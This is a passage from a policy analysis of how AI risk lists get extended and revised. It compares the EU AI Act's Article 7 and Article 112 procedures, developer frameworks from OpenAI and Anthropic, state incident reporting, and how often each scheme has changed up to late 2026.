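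How much work a new item adds depends on what it requires. Eisenberg and colleagues began with more than 100 controls, at least one for each risk, and merged them into about 40 because testing, documentation and monitoring often dealt with several risks at once. On average, each control addresses about four scenarios. This suggests that the work grows more slowly than the list, though counting controls overstates the work saved, since a single control can require a company to build an entire security programme.

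The companies' argument is therefore strongest for items that need expensive specialist tests and can stop a release, and much weaker for items that only require a named employee to monitor a harm and publish the findings. A company could keep three or four thresholds for catastrophes and still publish a longer second list showing who deals with each of the other harms and under which policy. The school could then see that the thresholds were never meant to cover dependence, and it would know whom to ask about it.

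### Procedures for leftover harms

Any list will miss something, so it matters how a harm can get onto it later. The table compares five existing routes.

| Route | Who decides | What qualifies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a use to Annex III (AI Act, Article 7) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | A use in one of the eight listed areas that is at least as risky as those already there | The full high-risk duties |
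| Adding a ban to Article 5 | Parliament and the Council, through a new law | Any practice they agree to ban | A ban, with the Act's highest fines |
| Search for further systemic risks (EU Code of Practice) | The developer | A large-scale risk specific to the most capable models | The developer assesses the risk |
| OpenAI's Research Categories | OpenAI | A capability that fails at least one of its five tests but might contribute to severe harm | Further study, but no High or Critical threshold |
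| Incident reports (California and New York) | The developer reports to the state | A critical safety incident | A report, but no new category |

Only the two routes in the AI Act can lead directly to a binding duty. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the Commission's power by requiring it to consider, among other things, how much harm a use has already caused, whether people can opt out of the result, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether the harm is reversible. The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, but claims for damages do not count, so a victim's ability to sue for compensation is no reason to leave a use off the list.

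The biased tools for assessing permits and licences might qualify for the list. They plausibly belong in the area of essential public services, and applicants cannot opt out of the authority's decision. The Commission would have to show that the risk matches those already on the list, and Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, or six if either extended the period. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 7 starts to apply to Annex III on 2 December 2027. If that is right, the Commission cannot add the tools before then.

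A companion chatbot does not fit easily into any of the eight areas, so the Commission probably could not add it to the list. The areas get a separate review, and the European Commission's *Article 112* page gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the first one, with another every four years. Even if that review recommended a new area, Parliament and the Council would have to change the law. The illustrator who loses work to generated images is even less likely to be covered, because Article 7 concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a fall in income would be hard to present as any of these.

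The Commission must also check every year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need changing. Its first review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission consulted member states, companies, academics and the public, and searched databases of AI incidents. Most member states that discussed the bans with it saw no need to change them, and many said the same of the high-risk list in Annex III. They argued that it was too early to judge rules that authorities had hardly begun to apply.

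That is a reasonable argument about whether the existing categories work, but a weaker reason not to look for missing ones, because a harm outside the list produces no enforcement experience. The timing did not help either, since the Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025, about half a year before the Grok scandal. The review did identify nudifying tools as a possible gap, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary, but the EU institutions had already agreed to ban them before the Commission published the review.

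The review was more useful on less prominent subjects. For example, one member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission replied that several EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and kept the subject under observation. This is close to what a good procedure for leftover harms would require, because the Commission had to consider which other rules applied before it left the harm off the list.

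The other subject was chatbots for self-help and emotional support. The Commission said it needed more evidence and would monitor them in later reviews, so it will be watching for the kind of harm the man with the chatbot has suffered. But monitoring does not require companies to prevent that harm, and even if the evidence turns out to be strong, such chatbots do not fit the eight areas as they stand.

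Developers' own routes for adding risks are faster but depend on the developer's judgement. Under the Code of Practice, the developer looks for further risks in its own models, and a harm that a small, cheap model can cause equally well does not count as systemic. OpenAI's Research Categories could hold capabilities that later deserve a threshold. So far, the clearest change has been a removal, when OpenAI took nuclear and radiological capability off its tracked list in 2025.

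Incident reports could in principle reveal harms that nobody thought to list. The reporting duties in California and New York do this poorly because lawmakers limited them in advance to critical safety incidents. Public incident databases have no such limit, so the Commission's search of them is valuable, but they still miss harms that victims never notice.

### How fast lists change

Schemes differ greatly in how often their owners revise them.

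| Scheme | First version | Revisions by early December 2026 | Effect of the latest revisions on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | September 2023 | Eight, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026 | No category added since February |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | One, in April 2025 | Persuasion removed, nuclear capability moved to research |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | One, in July 2026 | Bans added on AI that makes intimate images without consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, several high-risk rules narrowed |
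| NIST's main framework | 2023 | None published | None yet, though the White House wants three subjects removed |
| MIT's risk repository | 2024 | Three | Multi-agent risks added |

Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 134 days, and its policy page still listed the July version as current on 2 December. The four updates after February changed definitions and procedures. In late April, for example, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons. The EU's single amendment did more than these four updates together to bring a new harm under a rule.

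Fast revision helps most when a definition turns out to be wrong. According to Anthropic, readers of the February version pointed out that its language on doubling could mean either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity, and the company corrected it 37 days later. A similar mistake in the AI Act could take years to fix. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which gives it good reason to keep its text easy to change.

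The drawback is that outsiders lose a fixed point of comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for automated research and new weapons. A reader who compares the two reports has to work out whether a different conclusion reflects a different model or a different threshold. The July revision also settled an open question about automated research in the way that makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic gave a reason, but a company that changes a threshold while its own models are approaching it will invite suspicion.

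The July version increases scrutiny by giving the trust new powers and requiring Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But it also narrows access inside the company. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the complete report. Anthropic now has to share it with at least 200 employees and give the others a lightly redacted copy. The company attributed this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

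Outsiders can comment on these changes only after the company has made them. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes it on or before the day it takes effect. By contrast, EU institutions published seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024, so companies and campaigners could object before it became law.

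Scrutiny matters more now that company policies influence legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic could drop its original, unconditional promise to pause without anyone else's consent, whereas EU lawmakers needed a majority in Parliament and the agreement of the member states to postpone the high-risk duties.

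Slow revision did not give European companies much stability either. The EU published the postponement on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties would have begun, so a firm that had prepared for August had spent money on compliance more than a year early.

AIRO and VAIR had the same problem on a small scale, because the AI Act kept changing during their design. The general concepts stayed largely the same from draft to draft while the specific terms changed, so the designers put them in separate files and could update the terms without disturbing the concepts. Annex III works in a similar way, since the Commission can add a use without reopening the whole Act. But lawmakers put the eight areas in the part that is hard to change, so a harm outside all of them has to wait for a new law.
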